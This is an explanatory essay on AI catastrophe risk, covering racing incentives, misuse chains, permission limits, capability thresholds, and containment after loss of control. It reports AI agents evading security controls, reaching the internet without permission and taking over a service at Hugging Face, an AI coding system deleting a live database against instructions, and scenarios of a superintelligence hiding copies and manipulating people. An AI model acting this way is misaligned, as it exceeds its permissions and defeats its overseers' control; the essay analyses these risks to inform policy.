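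In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Krueger (2023) objected to the word "accident". Krueger thought the word excuses people who should have known better and suggests that the solution is for developers to be more careful, when incentives will keep encouraging them to be less careful.

Other researchers disagreed in the comments. Rohin Shah said that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody in particular was at fault. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a term for an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on, because newcomers tend to assume that the danger must be a deliberate attack. But he agreed with Krueger that accident and misuse don't cover everything. For example, two countries at war might each use AI to win, and everyone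 might die in the crossfire.

Shah's point is a useful warning to anyone who wants to act on background causes. The Uber engineers were under pressure, but they still chose to switch off the emergency brake. One commenter on Whittlestone's post prefers the lawyers' scale, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. On that scale, a company that knows racing is dangerous and races anyway is at least reckless, whatever its incentives. Holding it liable would both assign blame and change the incentives of the next company.

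Whittlestone's co-author later decided that the categories mostly added confusion, and that it is enough to remember things go wrong through malice, incompetence, incentives or a mixture of them. This seems right, because a policymaker needs to know how much a particular risk would fall if the incentives changed, and answering that doesn't require a separate category.

### The case for acting early

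Easing competition could reduce the risk in all three main scenarios, and on pathways that nobody has thought of yet. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) make a similar case for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers extinction the likely result of the current course, and they expect the world to need the switch. But they argue that people who doubt it will be needed should want one too, because the power to monitor and restrict AI development would also help against terrorism and instability between countries.

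They rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low in a world that builds the switch and uses it. In a world of light regulation and racing companies, they rate the risks of loss of control and misuse as high and the risk of war as medium. These ratings are their own judgements, and they concede that a halt would be hard to implement and would delay the benefits of AI.

This approach is attractive partly because people can agree to build tools for controlling the pace of AI development without agreeing on when to use them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop such tools for automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down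 alone.

But an intervention can come too early. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter proposing that all laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory joined the pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading developers, argues that the idea made little sense at the time. The models of 2023, he says, were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models offer far more to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

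This argument works well for research but less well for institutions. Governments could have hired inspectors and begun talks on verification before there was a dangerous model. If they had started in 2023, the 2026 signatories might already have had some of the tools they were asking for.

### The case against

It is very hard to tell whether an intervention on a background cause has worked. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year, and a working treaty would halve it. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then 90% if the treaty works and 82% if it does nothing. Someone who starts 50% confident that the treaty works should be only about 53% confident after ten years without a catastrophe. Supporters would therefore need some other sign of success, and politicians may lose patience before supporters find one.

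No single company or government controls competition, either. A company that wants to slow down needs its rivals to do the same, but an agreement between them could count as illegal collusion. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* from the Ukrainian news site UA.News. Governments could allow a joint slowdown, but they compete too. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Some companies also profit from the race. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

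Even when an intervention works, the cause may return. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as an example of rivals cooperating to limit a destabilising technology, "at least for a while". The United States withdrew from it in 2002. A company's promises can be much shorter-lived. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A promise with that exception doesn't apply in a close race, when it would matter most.

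Acting on background causes also risks replacing one problem with another. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs of regulation that small companies can't. Having fewer competitors might reduce racing but give the remaining companies more power. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture, UA.News reports, because capture usually happens slowly and in private, while people are debating AI regulation in public. Whether the rules would favor large laboratories probably depends on which companies they cover. Amodei wants them to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but has not said where the threshold should be.

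### Why one company's pause leaves the race in place

Suppose two companies would each earn $10 billion from their next AI models. If one slows down and the other races, the racer takes $4 billion of the slower company's earnings. Each company that races also creates a risk of disaster, which costs the two companies $3 billion each on average. The table shows what each would earn, in billions of dollars.

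| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A: 10, B: 10 | A: 3, B: 11 |
| **A races** | A: 11, B: 3 | A: 4, B: 4 |

A and B each earn $1 billion more by racing, whatever the other does. So they both race and earn $4 billion each, when they could have earned $10 billion.

Now suppose B has a serious incident, and continuing before it has fixed the fault would cost it an extra $2 billion. B does better to pause, but A still does better to race, and so will B once it has fixed the fault. If a law instead fined any racing company $2 billion, both companies would do better to slow down for as long as the government enforced the law.

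OpenAI's pause in September 2026 resembles B's. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after its agents evaded security controls. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI describes the pause as coming "at a real competitive cost" and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If the pause had changed the incentives for everyone, OpenAI would have had less reason to complain.

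Anthropic's delay is a harder case. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that its main purpose was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and related work, according to UA.News. These steps go further than repairing a fault. But Amodei also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so he evidently thinks the delay sets Anthropic back relative to its rivals.

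Outsiders can't check how long Anthropic's delay was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date. The post accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned it in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, but it has put the general release of some newer ones on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

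### Attempts to change the race itself

Amodei believes that a company can change its rivals' incentives by example, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that when Anthropic hires someone who was attracted by one of its safety practices, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In September, Anthropic committed to admitting independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

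That is some evidence for the theory, but evaluators are probably easier to copy than a delay. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers this a bad trade-off because, in his view, even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

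*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Part of Amodei's plan was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law was an obstacle. Seventeen days later, on 29 September, the laboratories signed the White House accord and promised to police themselves. The accord was voluntary, so a company that broke it would face no legal penalty.

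On 30 November Amodei went further and asked Congress for a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, with an exemption for safety work. The proposed law would matter more even if its waiting period were also 14 days, because no company could gain by skipping the wait. OpenAI also called on 30 November for shared standards so that cautious companies would not be at a disadvantage, but it did not say who should enforce them.

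Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse and that regulation can change them. But Karpf questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, given that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement as of 2 December.

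### What would show that the incentives had changed?

The clearest evidence that acting on background causes has worked would be a company that delays a profitable model even though it has had no incident of its own and a rival is close behind. One such delay might only reflect the views of whoever runs the company. If several companies did this, including some whose leaders had opposed slowing down, it would be reasonable to conclude that their circumstances had changed. If the action has worked, the time companies spend on testing should also depend less on how close their rivals are.

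A law would be stronger evidence once a regulator had used it to block a training run or fine a large developer. If independent evaluators recorded a company's planned dates in advance, outsiders could tell a real delay from an ordinary change of schedule. A commitment that a company kept after falling behind would also be stronger evidence than one it kept while in the lead.

Share prices are hard to interpret as evidence of whether investors still punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced the delay, but Tech Trenches points out that the company was joining a major share index that day, which forced some funds to buy.

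Release dates are not much better, because companies train their models months before releasing them. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. These releases show that Google did not hold those models back, but they don't show whether it has slowed work on their successors.

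Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. If Anthropic does so and its rivals also wait until they meet a similar standard, that would be a sign that the incentives have changed. If a rival pulls ahead and Anthropic lowers its standard to catch up, the old incentives still apply.

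## What can be gained by acting on intermediate causes?

Measures against intermediate causes have a definite target, and a single organization can take some of them alone. A company can restrict a dangerous function of its own model, and a hospital can decide today what its AI agent may delete, whereas a treaty to slow the race between developers needs rivals to cooperate. The drawback is that such measures also restrict people who want a powerful model for something harmless, and they are most of its users.

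### The misuse chain

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) divides the deliberate use of AI for harm into the steps of a "misuse chain". Someone acquires the necessary capabilities and misuses them. The misuse causes harm by some route, such as exposing people to a faked image, and society can then respond. The capabilities are intermediate causes, and the misuse is usually the trigger.

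At the capability step, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, filter requests and answers, or check who its customers are. Cloud companies can check who is renting their computers. An attacker usually also needs things unrelated to AI. Someone with the design for a poison still needs the ingredients to make it, so controls on the sale of those chemicals belong to this step too.

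Later measures limit the harm or respond to it. A social media platform can label faked images, and an email provider can screen out fraudulent messages. Courts can punish the culprit, and officials can close the gap the culprit used. In 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early language model, to send 1,001 comments to a public consultation on Idaho's Medicaid programme. Officials took the comments seriously until the student revealed their source. Partly as a result, the federal government's website for public comments now has tests to keep out bots.

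Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer to act late in the chain, because restrictions on a model's capabilities also limit legitimate uses. A developer whose model is asked how best to hack a network can't tell whether the question comes from a criminal or from the network's own security team, but an investigator who sees what the person did with the answer can. Restricting the capability makes more sense when later measures would not be enough, when the harm would be very large, or when the restriction would barely affect legitimate users.

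Chemical weapons meet the first two conditions. People are hard to protect once an attacker has released one, so Anderljung and Hazell would offer drug-design models only through an online service that blocks highly toxic compounds, with an approval process for researchers who need those compounds. But the experiment that generated 40,000 candidate weapons ran on a 2015 MacBook with public data and software, so a determined group could manage without the service. Anderljung and Hazell accept this, and think controls on making the chemicals probably matter even more.

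Fraudulent emails look much like ordinary marketing, so a model that refused to write them would also refuse many honest customers. Better inbox protection would stop the fraudulent emails whether a person or a model wrote them.

Some measures at the capability step make misuse easier to detect rather than preventing it. If a developer puts an invisible watermark in every image its model makes, a forger can still use the model, but platforms can recognise the forgery more easily. Measures like this barely inconvenience honest users.

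### The cost to legitimate users

Anderljung and Hazell propose a way to compare the harm that a restriction prevents with the legitimate use that it blocks. Let *M* be the yearly harm from misuse and *U* the yearly value of legitimate use, both without the restriction. Let *m* be the share of the harm that the restriction prevents, and *u* the share of the legitimate value that it destroys. The restriction does more good than damage, before counting the cost of running it, if:

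(*M* / *U*) × (*m* / *u*) > 1

They call *M* / *U* the "value ratio" and *m* / *u* the "targetedness ratio". (Their verbal definition puts *u* on top, but their formula and their preference for a high ratio only make sense with *m* on top.)

Suppose people send a model a million legitimate requests a year, worth $10 each, and 100 harmful ones that each do $20,000 of damage. The value ratio is 0.2. A filter that blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 3% of the legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 30, and the product of the two ratios is 6. The filter prevents $1.8 million of damage and costs users $300,000.

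The filter is clearly worth having, even though it blocks 30,000 legitimate requests to stop 90 harmful ones. Almost everyone whose request is blocked will correctly conclude that it was blocked by mistake. If the filter blocked 20% of legitimate requests instead of 3%, it would cost $2 million and do more harm than good.

The calculation is much less certain for catastrophic misuse, because *M* then depends mostly on a small probability of an enormous loss. Someone who thinks the probability is ten times higher will accept a filter that is one-tenth as precise.

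Filters turn away some people who would have reduced the danger. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Any flaw they fail to find because of a refusal is still there for an attacker to exploit. Similarly, academics who lose access to a model can't look for its faults.

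### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

A restriction on one model also becomes less useful as more organisations learn to build equally good ones. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. It also reports that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 had needed. A rule that applied to every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually cover small firms and perhaps individuals. Rules that apply only to the most advanced models of the day may stay practical for longer, but they don't cover older models that are still dangerous.

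Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt to capabilities that have already spread. Their causal chain has five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Restrictions on capabilities act before development or diffusion. The other measures take it as given that the capability is available:

- *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt.
- *Defence* makes the initial harm less likely or smaller if someone does attempt it.
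- *Remedy* reduces the impact once the initial harm has happened.

In one of their examples, AI helps a terrorist group attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the target is an electricity grid. The initial harm is the loss of power, and the impact includes deaths in hospitals and damage to the economy. To avoid the attack, governments could agree to help each other trace and prosecute such groups, and could get better at spotting intruders in important networks. To defend against it, grid operators could use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses and share warnings. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, rehearsed plans for restarting the grid and compensation for the victims.

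The main advantage of these measures over restrictions is that they don't depend on knowing which model the attackers used or on the cooperation of its developer. The drawback is that many organisations have to act, including some with little money or expertise, whereas a restriction may need only one developer to act.

The boundaries between the categories are unclear. Bernardi and colleagues count detecting intruders as avoidance, although an intruder already inside the network has begun the attack. They accept that one could map the same events onto the chain in several equally valid ways. They offer the example to help people think of measures, without claiming that any particular measure is worth adopting.

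### Degrees of losing control

The misuse chain needs a person who means harm, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) deals with AI systems that can go wrong without one. It comes from Apollo Research, which studies whether advanced models deceive people or pursue goals of their own. The playbook reviews 130 works and finds 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 describe the outcome in enough detail to estimate its economic cost. It uses those 12 to distinguish three degrees of loss of control.

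A *deviation* does limited harm and is easy to stop. In one real case, an AI coding system wiped a company's live database after people had told it not to change anything. *Bounded loss of control* does great damage and is hard to contain, but people can eventually do so, perhaps at great sacrifice. *Strict loss of control* is total and permanent, as in human extinction. The threshold between a deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion of damage, adapted from a US government assessment of national emergencies. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

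Stix and colleagues do not count deviations as loss of control. The term increasingly appears in laws and company policies, and the researchers worry that people will stop taking it seriously if it covers every disobedient agent. They add that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

In principle the degrees depend on severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm). But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so every scenario on their graph gets the same score for each. The graph therefore can't show whether some scenarios are devastating but brief, or mild but impossible to stop, which an emergency planner would want to treat very differently.

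### Context, affordances and permissions

To prevent loss of control, Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an AI system's deployment context, affordances and permissions, all of which lie outside the model. The *deployment context* is the environment in which people use the system and the task they give it. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army has a different context from one that helps select targets. *Affordances* are the resources and connections through which the system can affect the world, such as internet access. *Permissions* are the actions it is authorised to take.

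The context for the hospital's maintenance agent is looking after computers that patients depend on. Its connection to the live records is an affordance, and its authority to delete them is a permission. The hospital could remove the connection if the agent doesn't need it, or otherwise let the agent read the records but not delete them.

Stix and colleagues identify critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research as the contexts where a malfunction could do the most damage. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

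People can apply these limits without understanding the inside of the model, but the limits make the system less useful. Apollo Research expects them to erode as models improve, because companies and armies will gain more by loosening them. A sufficiently advanced system might also persuade people to give it more access, or find a way around the restrictions.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues think that if the limits erode far enough, society will drift into a "state of vulnerability". This state is an intermediate cause, like the bomb wired into Dretske's car. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but a highly capable AI system has, or could get by itself, enough resources, affordances and permissions to cause bounded or strict loss of control. People may create the state by deploying the system too widely, or the system may create it by acquiring access that nobody meant it to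 have.

On their account, a malfunction turns this state into loss of control. The malfunction can be either misalignment or "pure malfunction", an error that has nothing to do with the system's goals. For example, an obscure string of characters made some early language models behave strangely. When a user asked what the string meant, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. A similar fault could be disastrous in a system that runs a power grid.

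Stix and colleagues argue that even solving misalignment would not make the state safe, because nobody can prove in advance that a complex system will never malfunction. They conclude that loss of control would probably happen eventually unless safeguards keep preventing it.

"Sooner or later" covers a very wide range of probabilities. If the chance of a sufficiently bad malfunction were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in a century would be 63%. At 0.01% a year, it would be 1%. The playbook doesn't estimate the yearly chance, and most malfunctions would not be the kind that could cause a disaster. The argument gives a strong reason to avoid the state of vulnerability, but it doesn't measure how urgent that is.

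### Thresholds as a rule for acting

The capability thresholds that leading developers rely on are a rule for acting at this stage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has one for cybersecurity, called Critical. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains, a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help.
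- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. When experts tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. By then OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards.

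OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September but withheld its most advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers would get these first, followed by approved defenders in an access programme called Daybreak. On 5 November the company introduced GPT‑6 Cyber, a specialised model for finding and fixing security flaws, which it also offers through Daybreak.

The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did. The Next Web points out that in August the company released another security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, because it had assessed that model as below Critical, while Astra had to wait. But controls separate from the framework, such as identity checks and monitoring, determined who could use GPT-5.6-Cyber.

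OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would also affect ordinary users, sometimes slowing, pausing or stopping legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

Setting a threshold early makes it harder for a company to invent an exception when a valuable model is ready. But the company still sets the test and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards. Monitoring accounts is especially important because it gives the company a chance to notice failed attempts before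 one succeeds.

A threshold for release can also come too late, because a model may do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security. It then built a simulation that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one situation and comes from the company that made the model.

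Thresholds are harder to set for loss of control. Stix and colleagues find no agreement on which abilities would be enough to cause it, or at what level. A model that is fairly good at several things, such as deception and hacking, might be more dangerous than one that is excellent at only one of them, and thresholds for single abilities would miss such a model.

### Measuring one link

To measure uplift, researchers have to compare people who have help from AI with people who don't.

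In a biology study published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that AI assistants could give the necessary skills to orders of magnitude more people. A tenfold increase in this trial would have meant a success rate of 66%, so the result is strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not help novices that much with these tasks.

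The result is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI having either doubled or halved the true success rate. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling would need roughly 320 people in each group.

Newer models might also do better. In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from its first model at the High level to its first at the Critical level in about seven months. Models may not have improved as fast at helping people with biology, since laboratory work takes manual skill as well as good instructions, but we can't learn this from a trial of mid-2025 models. Laboratory trials take months, so the models tested will usually be out of date by the time the results appear.

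The result also may not apply to people with scientific training, who would get past the steps where novices fail and might then benefit more from advice on the harder ones. Completing the laboratory work is only one step in an attack, and the result does not show how many people would attempt one or how far a pathogen would spread.

### When someone else supplies the capability

Suppose a restriction would stop 80% of the attackers who want to use a particular model. If 60% of those stopped could switch to an equally good model from another developer, the restriction would stop only 32% of all the attackers. If everyone could switch, it would stop nobody.

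A model that anyone can download is the hardest case. Bernardi and colleagues note that small teams can cheaply remove such a model's safeguards, and that some developers release models without safeguards. People can also steal or leak a model that its developer meant to keep private.

A restriction by one company often delays misuse rather than preventing it permanently. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) uses this argument to support giving defenders early access. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it supplies the tools, but the reasoning is sound. Suppose a new model could find 400 serious flaws, and defenders with early access can repair 50 a week. If attackers get an equivalent model after four weeks, 200 flaws remain. If they get it after eight weeks, none do. The eight-week delay would help little if defenders had no access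 or if software companies were slow to install the repairs.

A head start is probably less valuable in biology than in cybersecurity. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Restrictions on dangerous biological capabilities may therefore have to last years to achieve what a few weeks of restrictions can achieve in cybersecurity, and other developers are more likely to catch up in that time.

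Substitution matters much less for accidents. An electricity company that refuses to let its AI agent shut down the grid reduces the risk from that agent, even if another developer releases a more dangerous model the next day. But an attacker can give an AI system any permissions the attacker has. Limits on permissions are therefore more dependable against malfunctions than against misuse, as long as the company is willing to forgo the savings from relaxing them.

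## Can a catastrophe still be stopped once it has been triggered?

People can sometimes stop a catastrophe after it has been triggered, but they have to notice it in time and be able to bear the losses that stopping it would cause. Some people who doubt that AI could end humanity think this would be easy, because we would see the danger and switch the machines off. Several incidents caused by AI agents in 2026 give some evidence about how easy it would be, though none came close to a catastrophe.

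### The checkpoints argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs an argument that appears mostly in popular books and magazines. Its proponents accept that a superintelligence might one day exist and might have goals that conflict with ours, but they argue that people would have several chances to stop it before it could destroy humanity. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave a short version when he wrote of an imaginary doomsday computer, "The way to deal with this threat is straightforward: don't build one."

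Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that a superintelligence would at first need people to supply its energy and chips, so it would have a reason to preserve us, as we have a reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which they considered far off and which people could decide not to build. They added that it could kill large numbers of people only with access to the right infrastructure, so we should stop governments from building AI-controlled weapons of mass destruction.

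When asked in 2016 about AI causing human extinction, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, suggested that people would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, though mainly from people misusing it.

Swoboda and colleagues don't attribute the whole argument to any one person. In their version, the first premise is that a superintelligence would have to pass several distinct checkpoints before it could threaten humanity. The second lists five of them:

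- People decide whether to build a superintelligence.
- They decide whether to give up control of the resources it needs.
- They decide whether to develop a fully automated economy.
- They decide whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They can shut it down if it begins to pose a threat.

The third premise is that people can intervene at any checkpoint they encounter. The conclusion is that they can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

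This conclusion is about what people could do, and it would still be true if they wasted every opportunity. Inferring that the risk is low also requires assuming that people will usually recognise a checkpoint and act on it.

Only the first checkpoint comes before a superintelligence exists, and Swoboda and colleagues think it is the most promising. But to stop there, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous. Developers have failed to predict some of their models' abilities, and the tools for explaining what happens inside a model can give plausible but wrong answers. Everyone able to build the system would also have to hold back, and companies that profit from a model have a reason to play down its dangers.

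Swoboda and colleagues argue that because no laboratory joined the six-month pause proposed in 2023, we have little reason to expect companies to act responsibly when the stakes are highest. This evidence is weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused or delayed some of their own work, though no law requires their rivals to do the same.

Swoboda and colleagues are much more pessimistic about the other four checkpoints. By definition, a superintelligence would plan and persuade far better than people. It could make money on financial markets, manipulate people into giving it what it needs, and hack into weapons systems. It could also become so embedded in power grids and communications that shutting it down would badly disrupt society, and it could keep copies of itself elsewhere in case anyone tried.

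### Do the objections assume an opponent that always wins?

Most of the later checkpoints are decisions that people make. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could get the same result without anyone making those decisions. That is true of a system that succeeds at everything it tries. But a superintelligence is defined only as a much better planner than we are, and it can still fail when every available plan is risky.

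The objection about resources is the weakest. A system that made money from trading would still have to buy electricity and chips from people, who could cut it off if they found out it had deceived them. Hidden copies of the system would also need computers to run on. The strength of the objection about weapons depends on how people have built the weapons. If a weapon's lock has no network connection, a system can't hack it, though it might persuade the person who holds the key to open it.

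The objection about dependence is much stronger because it does not assume an AI that can outwit people. In the earlier blackout scenario, the faulty model was not resisting anyone, but switching it off would not have restored the power. An ordinary AI system can also become too disruptive to shut down, well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

Dividing the checkpoints into those before and after superintelligence also leaves out the systems in between, which could do enormous harm but people could still defeat. Emergency planning is most useful against these systems.

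### When regaining control is costly, and when it is impossible

Gruetzemacher, following the 2026 International AI Safety Report, counts a case as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, so all the work has to go into prevention. If it is still possible, people need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat and recover.

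People contain a system by cutting off what it needs to operate, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. A system acting worldwide needs all five, but one that only has to survive in a single region might manage with fewer. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | How far the measures reach | Against an accident | Against a system that resists |
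|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No further than a single data centre | Automatic kill switches; points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring; isolating the system |
| 1 | Serious limits on critical infrastructure, such as computing and networks | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators; splitting up national networks | Closing data centres and disconnecting networks, with help from other countries |
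| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Switching off power and factories, despite catastrophic harm |

Containment only stops the damage from growing. If officials restore the networks while the system still exists, the damage can start growing again. A hostile system might leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices. One proposal is to send another AI to hunt it down, but Gruetzemacher points out that this second AI would probably need as much freedom as the first. The surest method is to leave some infrastructure disconnected indefinitely or replace it, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage is already close to existential.

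Recovery can also go wrong. A government might restore electricity but keep the emergency powers it used to shut it off. Gruetzemacher would therefore judge a recovery partly by its speed and partly by whether it leaves people free to change course later.

Stopping an incident can go from difficult to impossible while officials are still deciding what to do. Gruetzemacher describes a brief window after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on computers that people can identify. Closing one data centre might be enough on the first day but useless a week later. The framework therefore depends on how soon people detect the escape, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection for future work. The framework also doesn't explain how officials would tell an accident from deliberate resistance during an incident, although the right response depends on which it is.

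### Two kinds of resilience

The first kind of resilience in Gruetzemacher's framework keeps containment possible however capable the AI becomes. It builds on work by RAND researchers, who argue that people do not have to outthink a superintelligence if their defences rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can overcome. For example, power stations could have a manual switch that no software can override, and turning the power back on could require two people to be present. A hostile system would then have to deceive or persuade somebody, and the attempt might fail or expose the system.

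This is a good reply to the idea that a superintelligence would defeat every late intervention, because the defences it describes would leave the system with fewer and riskier options. But people would still have to build those defences. Nobody has a complete list of the conditions that must hold for containment to remain possible, and Gruetzemacher doesn't know which organisation could manage the work. The examples also assume that the systems we consider secure today would withstand a superintelligence, and the manual switch only works if the person beside it is willing to pull it.

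The second kind is the secure supply of food, medicine and power described earlier, which would make people more willing to order a shutdown. Suppose that switching off a country's power would kill 100,000 people, and that a runaway AI system would kill 10 million if nobody stopped it. If the shutdown is certain to work, it saves lives on average when the threat has more than a 1% chance of being real. If the shutdown has only a 50% chance of working, the threat must have more than a 2% chance of being real. If stores of food and medicine would cut the deaths from a shutdown to 10,000, the two thresholds fall to 0.1% and 0.2%.

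No government is likely to order a shutdown over a 1% chance of catastrophe, since 99 times out of 100 it would kill 100,000 people for nothing. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence before any shutdown on this scale, but admits that officials may be unable to get it quickly. Resilience makes a mistaken shutdown less harmful, though it doesn't remove the conflict between confidence and speed. Food is probably the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. According to Gruetzemacher, no state has acted on their work.

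Gruetzemacher also suggests that strong preparations might deter a hostile system from attempting a takeover. This is speculative, because the system would have to know about the preparations and weigh its chances. Gruetzemacher notes that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

### The attack on Hugging Face

During the July 2026 hacking test mentioned earlier, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full hacking ability, but it meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from one another. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

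| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team sees some of this activity. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on call trace the activity to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service. They take it offline and revoke the agents' access. |
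| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet and exchanging messages. |
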